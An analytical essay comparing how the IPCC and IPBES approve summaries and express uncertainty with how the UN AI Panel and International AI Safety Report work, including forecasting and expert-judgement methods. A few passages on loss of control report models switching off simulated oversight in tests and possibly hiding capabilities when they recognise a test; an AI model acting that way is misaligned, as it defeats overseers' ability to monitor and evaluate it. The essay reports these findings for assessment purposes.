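The co-chairs of the working group run the session, with the authors beside them. Staff put the draft summary on a screen, and the delegates go through it sentence by sentence. Any government can ask for a change. The authors say whether the chapters support the new wording, and the co-chairs move on once nobody objects.

Authors may refuse any wording in the summary that contradicts the chapters. But all governments must consent to each sentence, so a single government can block a sentence however well the evidence supports it.

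When the plenary can't agree on a sentence, the co-chairs send it to a contact group, a smaller meeting usually led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. Authors attend and help look for wording that everyone can accept. The group might add a qualification, move a detail to a footnote or drop the sentence. The plenary then has to agree to the result.

In the best-known case, in Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a draft sentence that called the human influence on climate "appreciable". After a long argument, the IPCC's chairman, Bert Bolin, suggested "discernible", and the governments agreed. The authors then revised the chapter that the sentence summarized, which set off the 1996 dispute that led the IPCC to create the role of review editor.

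Governments took six days to approve the 33-page summary of the 1.5°C report. The March 2023 session to approve the sixth cycle's synthesis report was scheduled for five days and took seven. Overruns are hardest on small delegations, which can't cover several contact groups at once and may have to fly home before the end.

The executive summary of the UN AI Panel's preliminary report is three pages long, so at the IPCC's pace governments could approve it in a day. But the approval session is only a small part of the delay. In the IPCC's sixth assessment cycle, approval usually came six months after the literature cut-off. At the rates the UN panel cites, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 in that time.

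### Do governments stand by what they approved?

The main argument for approval is that governments find it hard to disown text they have agreed to. Many of the delegates who approve IPCC summaries also negotiate at the UN climate talks. After going through a summary in detail, they cannot easily claim at the talks that its findings are new to them or just one group's opinion.

The 1.5°C report tested this almost immediately. Governments approved its summary in October 2018. At the climate conference in Katowice that December, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would only agree to "note" it. Because the conference also works by consensus, it welcomed only the report's "timely completion". None of the four had blocked the summary in October, though the US had said then that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings.

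The record is better over a longer period. According to the approved summary, carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 to keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. All the parties included that figure in their decision at the Glasgow conference in 2021. The US had changed presidents by then, but Saudi Arabia and Russia still had the same governments.

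It is hard to tell how much the approval contributed. A year later, in Sharm el-Sheikh, the same countries adopted investment figures from reports by the International Energy Agency and the UN Environment Programme, which no plenary had approved line by line. Governments will evidently use unapproved numbers when it suits them, so approval probably matters more for numbers that some of them dislike.

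### What approval does to the text

Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) tested the common criticism that government approval reduces a summary to the lowest common denominator. In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, they compared drafts with the approved versions. Recent summaries generally grew by 17 to 53% during government review and approval, although politically sensitive passages on which governments could not agree shrank. By several measures of reading ease, the summaries were about as readable as other professionally edited assessment summaries.

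They also followed one summary through every stage. Most changes came before the plenary met, when the authors responded to governments' written comments. These changes mainly improved clarity, rigour and explanation. Changes during the plenary had more to do with policy relevance, the range of examples and nuances of expert judgement.

Some of the researchers had helped run the process they were evaluating, including Christopher Field, who had co-chaired Working Group II. An increase in length is also a poor measure of strength, because sentences get longer when delegates add qualifications. But the finding about timing suggests that an AI assessment body could get much of the benefit from written comments alone.

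The 2014 summary on cutting emissions is the clearest case of the approval process going wrong. The draft that governments met to approve in Berlin that April included figures that grouped countries by income. These showed that much of the recent growth in emissions came from upper-middle-income countries, a group that includes China. Several governments objected, and the figures were removed. The UN climate treaty divides countries into developed and developing, and grouping them by income suggested a different division of responsibility.

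Governments also shortened the section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, who helped lead the chapter it was based on, wrote that they had removed almost 75% of the text, including nearly all the explanations and examples. He thought the delegates had a conflict of interest, because the text assessed research on agreements they were negotiating, but he did not accuse them of bad faith.

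Contributors to the volume disagreed about the figures. In *Science* that July, David Victor and two colleagues defended classifying countries by more than the treaty's old categories. Navroz Dubash and two others replied, in effect, that the objections deserved consideration, because the way authors group countries affects who appears responsible for climate change. Both points seem right. The governments had a reasonable complaint about one way of presenting the data, but deleting the figures left readers of the summary with no alternative.

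Researchers could still easily find the deleted material in the longer parts of the report, which governments do not approve line by line. But a minister who read only the summary would not have known the material existed.

Governments would probably dispute similar parts of an AI summary. They might well approve a sentence on how language models learn, but they would be more likely to dispute the United Nations report's estimate that the US has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. They might also dispute its warning that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture". Delegates who also negotiate over chip exports or access to computing power would have the same conflict of interest as the negotiators in Berlin.

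### Six meetings without a timetable

Governments also decide when the IPCC's reports appear, but in the seventh cycle they have been unable to agree on dates. They first failed in Istanbul in January 2024, and by October 2026 they had failed at six sessions in a row. After the fourth failure, in Lima in October 2025, Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025) reported that even "once-routine" issues had become contentious.

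The parties to the Paris Agreement review progress every five years in a global stocktake, and the second one ends in 2028. Many countries, including small island states, want all three main volumes ready in time for it. Others, including India and China, have argued that this would rush the work.

*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) sets out the second position. The IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, so finishing by mid-2028 would give them less than three years, which Bomzan calls unprecedented. Countries that hold this position also object to "politicising" the science by tying it to the stocktake. Bomzan writes for the Third World Network, which often supports developing countries' positions. But the concern about workload is reasonable, because authors from poorer countries are the most likely to lack research assistants.

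Governments have been slow to compromise on the timetable. The session in Hangzhou in early 2025 ran more than 30 hours over, as IISD reports, and produced outlines for the three volumes but no dates. In Lima that October, both sides held to their positions after a proposal with longer timelines, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *63rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-63)* (2025). The timetable was not on the provisional agenda for Bangkok in March 2026. Carbon Brief's *Frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock* reports that governments added it on the first day, after objections from countries including Algeria, China, Egypt, India and Kenya.

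In Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates narrowed seven options down to four.

| | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| Option 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| Option 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| Option 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The remaining differences are small for a dispute that has lasted nearly three years. All four options put the first volume within a month of the same date. The second volume's date varies by nine months and the third's by ten. The stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, before the second or third volume would appear under any option. The faster timetables would therefore mainly help the political phase at the end of 2028.

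The session ended without a decision and resumed online in December. Early on 4 December, governments agreed a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable again (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026). Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) describes the budget as only partial. Scientists writing the IPCC reports can keep working, but they still do not know when the reports are due. *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal* (Varadhan, 2026) warns that countries may have to decide their next steps without an agreed view on questions such as how far warming can be reversed.

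This problem comes from the same consensus rule as line-by-line approval, though line-by-line approval did not cause it, because governments have yet to see a draft. A report that arrives too late for a decision can be as little use to the people making it as one with the relevant paragraph removed. The UN AI Panel is better protected because its founding General Assembly resolution requires a report every year and a presentation at each Global Dialogue, so governments do not have to agree on a new timetable.

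### What happened when the United States left

On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and IPBES. He told departments to stop taking part in them and funding them as soon as possible. The US could return to the IPCC fairly easily, because any UN member can join.

Money was the most immediate problem. The US had long been the largest contributor to the IPCC's trust fund, and by March the panel's budget was under significant pressure, according to the news service Table.Media. The US withdrawal doesn't fully explain the dispute over the 2027 budget, since the panel was also arguing about the timetable at the same sessions, but a panel with less money in reserve has less time to resolve a deadlock.

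The scientific work was less vulnerable to the US withdrawal. The 55 American authors on the IPCC's seventh assessment serve as individuals, so they did not have to leave with their government. IPBES met a month after the order and approved its business assessment without US backing. The longer-term loss, which is harder to measure, is that an IPCC summary approved without the US will lack the agreement of the country that has emitted the most carbon dioxide in total.

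The withdrawal also shows a weakness in the consensus rule. Only governments that stay can block a text. The IPCC lost money and some authority when the US left, but the governments that stayed are the ones that have kept it from setting a timetable.

### Buy-in for AI reports that no government approves

The second AI Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026, less than four weeks after the withdrawal order. The US had backed the first edition but did not back this one. According to *Time*, Bengio said the US had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to support the final version. It is unclear whether officials objected to something in the text or to international reports of this kind in general.

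Later that month the US voted against appointing the UN AI Panel's members. The General Assembly had adopted the panel's founding resolution without a vote, but this time the US asked for a recorded vote, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*.

Within about six weeks, the US rejected two bodies whose summaries governments approve and two whose reports governments do not approve. A right of approval therefore probably would not have won US support. The US's stated objection to the panel was the UN's role, which better wording could not have resolved.

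Requiring governments to approve the text increases the damage a refusal can do. The AI Safety Report lost an important supporter but still came out in time for the summit in India, and the UN panel started work within weeks of the vote. Under a consensus rule, a government that wanted to stop either report could have stayed in the process and withheld its agreement.

Because governments do not approve the text of these reports, support for them is hard to measure. The 117 countries that voted for the UN panel's members approved only a list of names, before the panel had written anything. Two countries voted against, two abstained, and more than 70 of the UN's 193 members did not take part. China has a nominee on the AI Safety Report's advisory panel, but it was not asked to vote on either report's findings.

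A better test comes in May 2027, at the second Global Dialogue. The Center on International Cooperation notes that governments still differ on the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance, but the Dialogue's co-chairs must try to get them to agree on "common understandings" of the priorities. Governments could cite the panel's findings in that text, merely note them or leave them out. The argument from Katowice may well come up again, but by then the panel's report should already be public and no delegation will be able to change it.

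### Who writes the rules

The plenaries of the IPCC and IPBES wrote their own rules on choosing experts, handling conflicts of interest, reviewing drafts and approving text. The UN AI Panel has no plenary, and its founding resolution specifies what the panel should produce but contains almost nothing on how to decide the content.

Earlier drafts of the UN General Assembly resolution had more detail. The first, from March 2025, described a 40-member advisory committee and a separate committee of 20 experts, and listed the experts' duties. By June, the draft had less detail about how the panel would work, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The lack of detail leaves the panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs to write the rules themselves, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out.

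They do not appear to have published any by early December 2026. Tucker and colleagues objected in July that the panel had not explained how it decides what to write when members disagree, or how much agreement counts as a consensus. The preliminary report mentions only a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point.

If the experts set the rules, they can replace a faulty procedure without waiting for 193 governments. But they can also change a procedure halfway through a report because it has become inconvenient, and outsiders will not know if the rules are unpublished.

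The EU reached a reasonable compromise for its own scientific panel on AI. Under the European Commission's regulation, the panel adopts its rules by simple majority, on a proposal from its secretariat, and must review them at least every two years. The regulation lists what the rules must cover, including voting and how the panel carries out its tasks. The secretariat must also agree to the rules. At the UN, that requirement would give officials too much influence, but the General Assembly could copy the list without it.

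The UN General Assembly may reconsider the terms of its scientific panel on AI in September 2027, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact. This is a risk for the panel, because governments that cannot change a sentence they dislike could try to change the panel's mandate instead, or add the right to approve the text that they left out in 2025. The panel would be in a stronger position if, by then, it had published sensible rules and followed them for its first comprehensive report.

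### Influence without a veto

Governments can take part in an assessment without approving each line.

| Arrangement | What a government can do | Can one government block the report? | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line-by-line approval | Object to any sentence | In effect, yes | IPCC and IPBES summaries |
| Approval by two-thirds vote | Propose changes for other governments to vote on | No, but 14 of 40 could | Proposed for the UN AI Panel |
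| Footnotes of dissent | Record an objection next to the text | No | Allowed at the AI Safety Report, through advisers |
| Written comments | Ask the authors for changes | No | IPCC and IPBES drafts; the AI Safety Report |
| Setting questions | Ask the experts to cover a subject | Only if all governments must agree on the list | IPCC and IPBES outlines |

In the second arrangement, proposed by Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, a council of 40 member states would approve the annual report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. Any state could record its dissent in a footnote.

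They wanted to win political support without letting one country delay a yearly report. They argue that governments give more publicity to a report they have had a part in, and they cite the International Atomic Energy Agency and the UN's civil aviation body, where elected councils of states already oversee technical experts.

This proposal would stop a single government from vetoing text, but it would create another problem. At the IPCC, governments can delete a finding but cannot make the authors accept a false one. Under the proposal, 27 governments could overrule the experts and put their own wording in the report. Even if they rarely did, readers would have to wonder whether they had, and a government that had lost the vote would have a good reason to reject the whole report. It makes sense for states to vote on standards for nuclear safety or aviation, which are partly decisions about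 what countries should do, but whether a model can find flaws in software is a question of fact.

Footnotes recording governments' objections are worth having even if governments do not vote on the text. A government that objects to a finding could say so under its own name, in a few lines, by a fixed date. It should have to say whether it disputes the evidence or only dislikes what the evidence implies for policy. Adding no footnote would not count as endorsing the report, but it would make it more awkward for a government to claim later that the finding was obviously wrong.

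Governments could use footnotes to cast doubt on any passage that embarrassed them. A strict length limit would help, and so would printing the experts' reply directly below each footnote. Even a bad footnote does less harm than a deletion, because the reader can still see the finding.

Written comments from governments would improve the text more than government approval would, if Mach and colleagues' results carry over to AI. Three weeks should be enough for governments to comment on a short summary. The panel could then publish the comments with its replies, which the AI Safety Report does not do. Written review favours governments with specialist staff, and only 47 governments commented on the IPCC's 2021 climate volume. Regional briefings before the deadline would help smaller countries take part.

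Governments should also be able to propose questions, as long as they do not all have to agree on the list. The UN panel has offered to take on tasks that member states set, and it could accept requests from any state while keeping the right to refuse. Its co-chairs may already meet the General Assembly up to twice a year to hear governments' views. If one of those meetings took place before the experts settled the outline, governments could ask them to add a missing subject.

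## How should a report state uncertainty and disagreement?

The IPCC and IPBES each give their authors a fixed list of words to say how sure they are, but neither AI report does. The IPBES labels would suit much of the evidence on AI, but the IPCC's probability words often would not, because researchers rarely have the repeated studies or agreed models needed to work out a probability. Forecasts that someone checks later could partly make up for this.

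### The IPCC's two scales

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out rules that the IPCC kept for its sixth assessment. An author team rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. It also rates agreement as low, medium or high. The team uses these ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". No formula connects the ratings to the level, so the team has to explain its choice in the chapter. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team reports both ratings and gives no confidence level.

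The IPCC distinguishes confidence from probability, which it expresses on a separate likelihood scale. Authors use that scale when they can estimate the probability of an outcome and have high confidence in the estimate.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
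| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". Authors should pick the most informative term. They should not write "about as likely as not" to mean that they do not know.

The IPCC's 2021 estimate of human-caused warming shows how authors use both calculation and judgement to choose a label. The IPCC authors had three studies, each with a different method of separating human influence from natural causes such as volcanoes. Each study gave a range with a 90% chance of containing the true value. The authors took the smallest range, to the nearest tenth of a degree, that covered all three, which was 0.8 to 1.3°C. Based on the calculation alone, they could have called this range "very likely". They chose "likely" because the studies might share weaknesses, such as climate models that understate natural variation.

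### The four boxes at IPBES

IPBES asks the same two questions about evidence and agreement, but has only four main answers.

| | Little evidence | Much evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Established but incomplete | Well established |
| Low agreement | Inconclusive | Unresolved |

Authors must assign one of these terms to every key finding. They may add a likelihood term from a scale like the IPCC's, but many ecological questions lack the data for one.

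The pollinator assessment found that many wild bees and butterflies were declining in north-west Europe and North America, and called this "established but incomplete" because the studies broadly agreed but were too few and too patchy for a higher label. The summary that governments approved added a caveat missing from the chapter, that data for other regions were insufficient for general conclusions. The assessment gave the label "well established" to a narrower finding, that wild bees on farmland become much scarcer over a few hundred metres as one moves away from field margins and patches of natural habitat. That label requires a synthesis or several independent studies that agree.

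IPBES also advises authors to avoid the terms "unresolved" and "established but incomplete" where they can, by rewording findings to state what is known. This makes summaries clearer, but it would be bad advice for an AI panel. A government deciding whether to rely on a safety test needs to know that the evidence is incomplete, and an author who reports only what is known may leave that out.

### What readers take the words to mean

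The psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues tested the IPCC's likelihood words in 2009. They gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability each one conveyed. The answers differed significantly from the official meanings, even among people who had the IPCC's table of those meanings in front of them.

A larger experiment followed in 2014, with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Some read sentences with the words alone and had the table available, while others read sentences that printed the range next to the word. The first group chose probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, reading "very likely" as less probable and "very unlikely" as more probable. Printing the numbers brought answers closer to the official meanings and helped people tell the terms apart, but it did not remove the error. The pattern was much the same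 in every language, which is relevant to the IPCC because it publishes in six.

Even IPCC authors do not always read the scales as intended. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed experts who had written for the IPCC. Physical scientists knew the guidance better than the other experts and followed it more often. The experts gave wider probability ranges when a sentence combined a likelihood term with "medium confidence" instead of "high confidence". They were mixing two scales that the guidance keeps separate, which is understandable because a probability seems vaguer when one has less confidence in it.

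Mastrandrea and colleagues note that readers may interpret a likelihood term differently depending on how serious the outcome is. An AI panel that uses such terms should therefore print the numbers with them every time. It should probably not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

### Do consensus reports understate extremes?

In 2013 the historians of science Keynyn Brysse and Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and fear accusations of alarmism, so they demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a mild one. A consensus process could add to this tendency, because extreme estimates often rest on a few studies and a group can agree more easily on the middle of the range.

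Sea level is the best evidence for the charge. The 2007 report left faster ice flow out of its main range. Stefan Rahmstorf and two colleagues then reported in 2012 that satellites showed the sea rising by 3.2 millimetres a year, 60% faster than the IPCC's central estimate of 2 millimetres. Arctic summer sea ice had also shrunk faster than most models predicted.

But the same 2012 comparison found that temperatures had risen about as projected. The IPCC has also overstated change. Its first report, in 1990, predicted 0.3°C of warming per decade if emissions continued to grow, but the rate since then has been nearer 0.2°C, partly because some emissions grew more slowly than assumed. The false date for the Himalayan glaciers was another overstatement. The IPCC seems to have understated change mainly where scientists knew of a process but could not yet model it, rather than out of general timidity.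 Political softening of the summary cannot explain the sea-level case, because scientists made that choice when they wrote the chapter.

The IPCC's guidance now encourages authors to report the unlikely outcomes at either end of a distribution. IPBES tells its authors not to drop improbable but very harmful events for the sake of consensus. In 2021 the IPCC described "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes" separately, including the collapse of ice sheets and abrupt changes in ocean currents. Under very high emissions, it could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150.

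AI assessors could treat "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes separately, as the IPCC does, but they should change the name. The IPCC's definition covers outcomes whose probability is low *or not well known*, while the name includes only "low". Experts dispute whether the likelihood of losing control over AI is low. "Severe outcomes of unknown likelihood" would be a clumsier name, but it would not take a side in that dispute.

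### How the four bodies record disagreement

The IPCC gives a finding a lower confidence rating when there is "low agreement" on it. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask each team to decide early where it needs one collective view and where it should describe several. They also warn that groups tend to converge on an opinion and become overconfident in it, and suggest that members write down their own estimates before discussing them. An author has no formal way to dissent from the result. When the economist Richard Tol thought a draft summary for the 2014 report was too alarmist, he had his name removed from it.

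IPBES labels a finding "unresolved" when many studies exist but their conclusions do not agree. It also requires its review editors to ensure that genuine controversies appear in the text and that authors use the confidence terms consistently.

The AI Safety Report expresses uncertainty in ordinary words. The 2026 edition says that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks" but doesn't give a probability for "likely", so a reader could take it to mean 60% or 95%. Instead of uncertainty labels, most sections have a passage on evidence gaps, which is often more informative than a label would be because it explains what researchers have yet to measure.

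The UK government's notice *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety Expert Advisory Panel* (2024) says the report should explain where and why experts in the wider field disagree. Bengio's team does this well for loss of control, tracing the dispute to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. The team cites six works for the view that human extinction is a plausible result and four for the view that such catastrophes are implausible. Readers can follow up both sides, but the number of citations doesn't show how many experts hold each view. The report also says that its own contributors "differ on some points", but not which ones.

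Readers of the UN AI Panel's report can tell less about how far its members agree. The panel claims "broad consensus" without stating how many members must agree, so a sentence that all 40 accept looks the same as one that ten reject. Because no member has to endorse every point, any member can also disown an awkward sentence later without having objected to it in print.

Tucker and colleagues object that the panel has a mandate to document disagreement as well as consensus, yet presents a "smoothed" version without the disagreement. This is partly unfair, because the panel does report disputes in the research, such as whether AI interfered in particular elections, but it leaves out any dispute among its members. The confusion may start with what people expect of the panel. United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) describes it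 as a "mechanism for reaching consensus", which is a different job from recording disagreement.

The panel could easily fix this by printing a count beside each main finding, such as "agree 34, disagree 3, no view 3". Members who know little about a subject should be free to give no view, because an agriculture specialist's opinion, for example, adds little to a finding on biological weapons. Those who disagree could explain why in two or three sentences.

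### Trying the labels on AI findings

The labels below are a rough attempt to apply the IPCC and IPBES rules to claims in the AI reports, using the evidence those reports cite.

| Claim | IPCC terms | IPBES label |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI systems cannot cause a severe loss of control | Medium evidence, high agreement; medium confidence | Established but incomplete |
| Future AI systems will cause one | Limited evidence, low agreement; no confidence level | Inconclusive |
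| AI has reduced employment among young workers in exposed jobs | Medium evidence, low agreement | Unresolved |
| National institutions explain why studies of employment differ | Limited evidence, low agreement; no confidence level | Inconclusive |

On loss of control, the AI Safety Report states that "current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks". Several kinds of evidence supported this in February 2026. Models had switched off simulated oversight in laboratory tests, but they lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. The evidence does not qualify as "robust" because models that recognise a test may hide what they can do. The labels fit, but the label for this finding should also give a date, which climate scientists seldom need to do, because the finding describes AI systems from before December 2025.

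The scales work less well for future systems. "Inconclusive" accurately describes the evidence on severe loss of control, since nobody has observed it and experts have no agreed model of how it would happen. But the same label could apply to a trivial question that nobody has studied, because it describes the state of knowledge and not the stakes. A report would therefore also need to state how bad the outcome could be. The likelihood scale doesn't help here, because any number would be based on opinion.

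The UN panel cites a fall in employment among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI and near-zero effects in Denmark, and concludes that "the same technology can produce different outcomes in different institutional environments". That is possible, but the AI Safety Report cites a national study from the United States that, like the Danish one, found no clear relationship between AI and overall employment. It also cites research in which employment among older American workers in exposed jobs held steady or rose. The contrast may therefore reflect a difference between young workers and the whole workforce rather than between the two countries. If the panel had needed to defend a confidence label for its explanation, it would probably have noticed that no study it cites tests that explanation.

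### Scenarios

The AI Safety Report includes four scenarios for 2030 that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, developed with expert advice.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human help |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants on structured tasks |
| Progress continues | Complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer |
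| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks |

The report calls all four scenarios plausible and does not rank them. The IPCC also gives no probabilities for its emission scenarios, but with better reason, because future emissions depend largely on what governments choose to do. Whether AI progress stalls depends much more on facts about the technology, and someone could collect experts' opinions on those facts.

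Unranked scenarios are still useful for testing a policy, because a minister can ask whether a law would work in all four. The scenarios become less useful if nobody removes the outdated ones. In the first scenario, capabilities stop improving soon after 2025, but METR was still reporting rapid improvement in November 2026. The next edition should say which scenarios have become less plausible, and why.

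### Structured expert judgement

When models fail, assessors can question experts systematically. In a 2019 study, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues asked 22 specialists how much the ice sheets might add to sea level. They also asked test questions with known answers, and gave more weight to the experts whose estimates and stated uncertainty did best on them. The IPCC used the results in 2021 for its low-confidence sea-level projections, where expert judgement helped to supply the extreme figure that the models alone could not.

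In a similar pilot study on AI, cited in the UK government's 2026 report, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years. The median estimate was 20% among experts on AI forecasting and 8% among "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events in general. Both estimates count as "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. The report was right to print the numbers, because the difference between them matters for an outcome this important.

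Surveying experts can also show what they disagree about. The UN panel describes a survey that asked economists, AI researchers and others to forecast productivity growth in the United States. The economists' median forecast for 2030 was 1.2% a year, rising to 1.9–2.0% if AI advanced rapidly. Most of the disagreement remained even when the experts assumed the same pace of AI progress. They disagreed mainly about how the economy would absorb AI, which a better forecast of AI capabilities would not settle.

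Jackson and colleagues discuss using Bayesian networks for risks such as an AI-assisted cyberattack. These networks break an outcome into linked steps and give each step a probability that depends on the earlier ones. Suppose an attack needs three steps, and each has a 50% chance of success once the previous one has worked. The attack's overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. If a new test shows that AI raises the last step's chance to 80%, the overall chance rises to 20%. Experts who disagree about the overall chance can see which step they disagree about.

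The weakness is that experts may disagree about the steps themselves. Jackson and colleagues note that experts dispute both the structure of catastrophic AI risk scenarios and the numbers in them, and find it hard to give well-calibrated probabilities. Averaging answers from people who have different scenarios in mind produces a number that none of them believes. Jackson and colleagues describe one approach that gives broad bands of risk with the assumptions written out, which seems more honest for now.

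### Forecasts that someone scores

A forecast is more useful if people can later find out how good it was. One common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gave 80% to something that happened scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and one who gave it 20% scores 0.64. Assessors can check verbal labels similarly. Over many statements, at least two-thirds of the outcomes they called "likely" should occur.

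The IPCC must wait decades to check many of its projections, but an AI panel that reports every year could score the previous year's forecasts in each new report.

The AI Safety Report contains a forecast that can already be compared with events. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 50% chance that AI would score 75% by 2030 on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions. By mid-2026, the UN panel was reporting a best score of 88%. The two measures may not match exactly, but the UN figure also covers harder problems, so the experts almost certainly expected slower progress than occurred. One forecast cannot show that they are generally too cautious, but the UN panel also notes that AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad earlier than many experts had predicted.

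Experts can also overestimate how useful AI is. In an experiment that the AI Safety Report describes, experienced software developers believed AI was speeding them up, but it made them 19% slower on complex tasks. The tools have improved since, but this mistake is a reason to score experts' judgements about AI's usefulness as well as its capability.

Choosing questions to forecast is difficult. A benchmark on which AI already scores 88% leaves little to forecast, and METR's time horizons have become unreliable at the top end. Nobody could score the UN panel's own outlook, because it places "self-improving agents" in the "long-term" without a date or a probability. Forecasters can predict the steps that would have to come before a catastrophe, such as a model renting computing power and copying itself onto it without help by the end of 2027, so that they don't have to wait for the catastrophe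 to check their forecasts.

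## Should one body assess AI, or several?

Several bodies would serve governments better than one, as long as they work at different speeds and check one another. The present bodies do neither very well, because the AI Safety Report and the UN AI Panel both report about once a year, and Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. None of the main designs from researchers between 2023 and 2025 proposed this setup.

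### Four designs

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI modelled on the IPCC and IPBES. Its authors included Bengio and employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which followed a workshop in July 2024, recommended two complementary reports. In 2025 Morse and colleagues designed a single UN panel with several layers, and Bommasani argued that the NeurIPS conference should lead. Robert Trager of Oxford helped write the first three proposals, so they are not fully independent of one another.

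| Design | Structure | Outputs | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | An intergovernmental body, with mostly scientists in its working groups | Assessments of key topics, a shared conceptual framework, research agendas | Not specified |
| Two complementary reports | A UN process that closely involves governments, and a separate one led by independent scientists | A broad UN report and a narrow report on risks from advanced AI | Every few years for the UN report, at least yearly for the other |
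| Layered UN panel | A council of 40 states, a committee of 15–20 experts, four working groups of 15–20 | Working-group reports, ad hoc reports, one comprehensive report | Every six months, as needed, yearly |
| NeurIPS | A standing group of AI researchers | Surveys, debates, a conference track for papers on policy | Work all year, conclusions at the December conference |

Ho and colleagues were the most doubtful about their own proposal, a commission on advanced AI. The IPCC could draw on an established science, which gave its experts some protection from political pressure, but there was little research on the risks of advanced AI. The commission could encourage more by holding conferences and publishing research agendas. It would still have to choose between broad membership, which would make it legitimate, and a smaller group, which might agree more easily. They concluded that the commission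 might fail to build consensus, and that the speed of change in AI might call for "less institutionalized and politically authoritative" panels.

Pouget and colleagues started from the conflicts between an assessment's goals. Including more countries slows a report down, covering more subjects makes it less coherent, and requiring peer review excludes the newest information, which companies hold. A single process has to compromise on all three, whereas two can each make different choices. Pouget and colleagues admitted that copying the IPCC might be too ambitious for the UN, because similar bodies have not matched its influence.

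Pouget and colleagues also could not find an ideal host for the independent report. The network of government AI safety institutes had the technical knowledge but represented only a few, mostly rich, countries. The OECD has long published yearly technical reports, but it was unlikely to include China as an equal. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific organisations from around the world, was more inclusive but often has to raise money project by project. Pouget and colleagues rated the institutes as the best able to withstand political disputes, since a small group doing technical work seemed unlikely to fall out badly. The US decision not to back the 2026 AI Safety Report suggests that this rating was too high.

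The design by Morse and colleagues would need the most people, with 75 to 100 experts in addition to the council of states. Its four working groups would cover capabilities and risks, wider impacts, access to AI, and sustainable development. Each group would publish a report and an update six months later, so the committee would have eight documents to combine into the annual report. Morse and colleagues expected the workload to drive some experts out early, so they wanted each group to have an organisation as vice-chair to preserve its experience.

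Bommasani's plan is the easiest to try, because NeurIPS already brings together more than 16,000 people. It would begin with narrow technical questions, such as whether dangerous models can be identified by the amount of computing power used to train them. Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount. Some researchers think this approach is workable, others reject it, and others would use it only alongside different measures. NeurIPS could survey its members, stage a debate and survey them again.

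Bommasani accepts that AI researchers disagree deeply, but argues that they can still find common ground, for instance on the need for better ways to measure AI. He also acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on money from AI companies, and thinks the conference could manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. That seems too optimistic, because a biased consensus could affect a law, not just one paper as a biased review does.

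### What the UN adopted

In March 2025, UN negotiators were still considering two committees. In June, the United Nations (2025) circulated a draft with a single panel of 40 members, and the General Assembly kept that structure in August.

| Proposed feature | What the resolution says |
|---|---|
| An annual report, presented at the Global Dialogue | Included |
| Short reports on urgent topics | Included, as thematic briefs |
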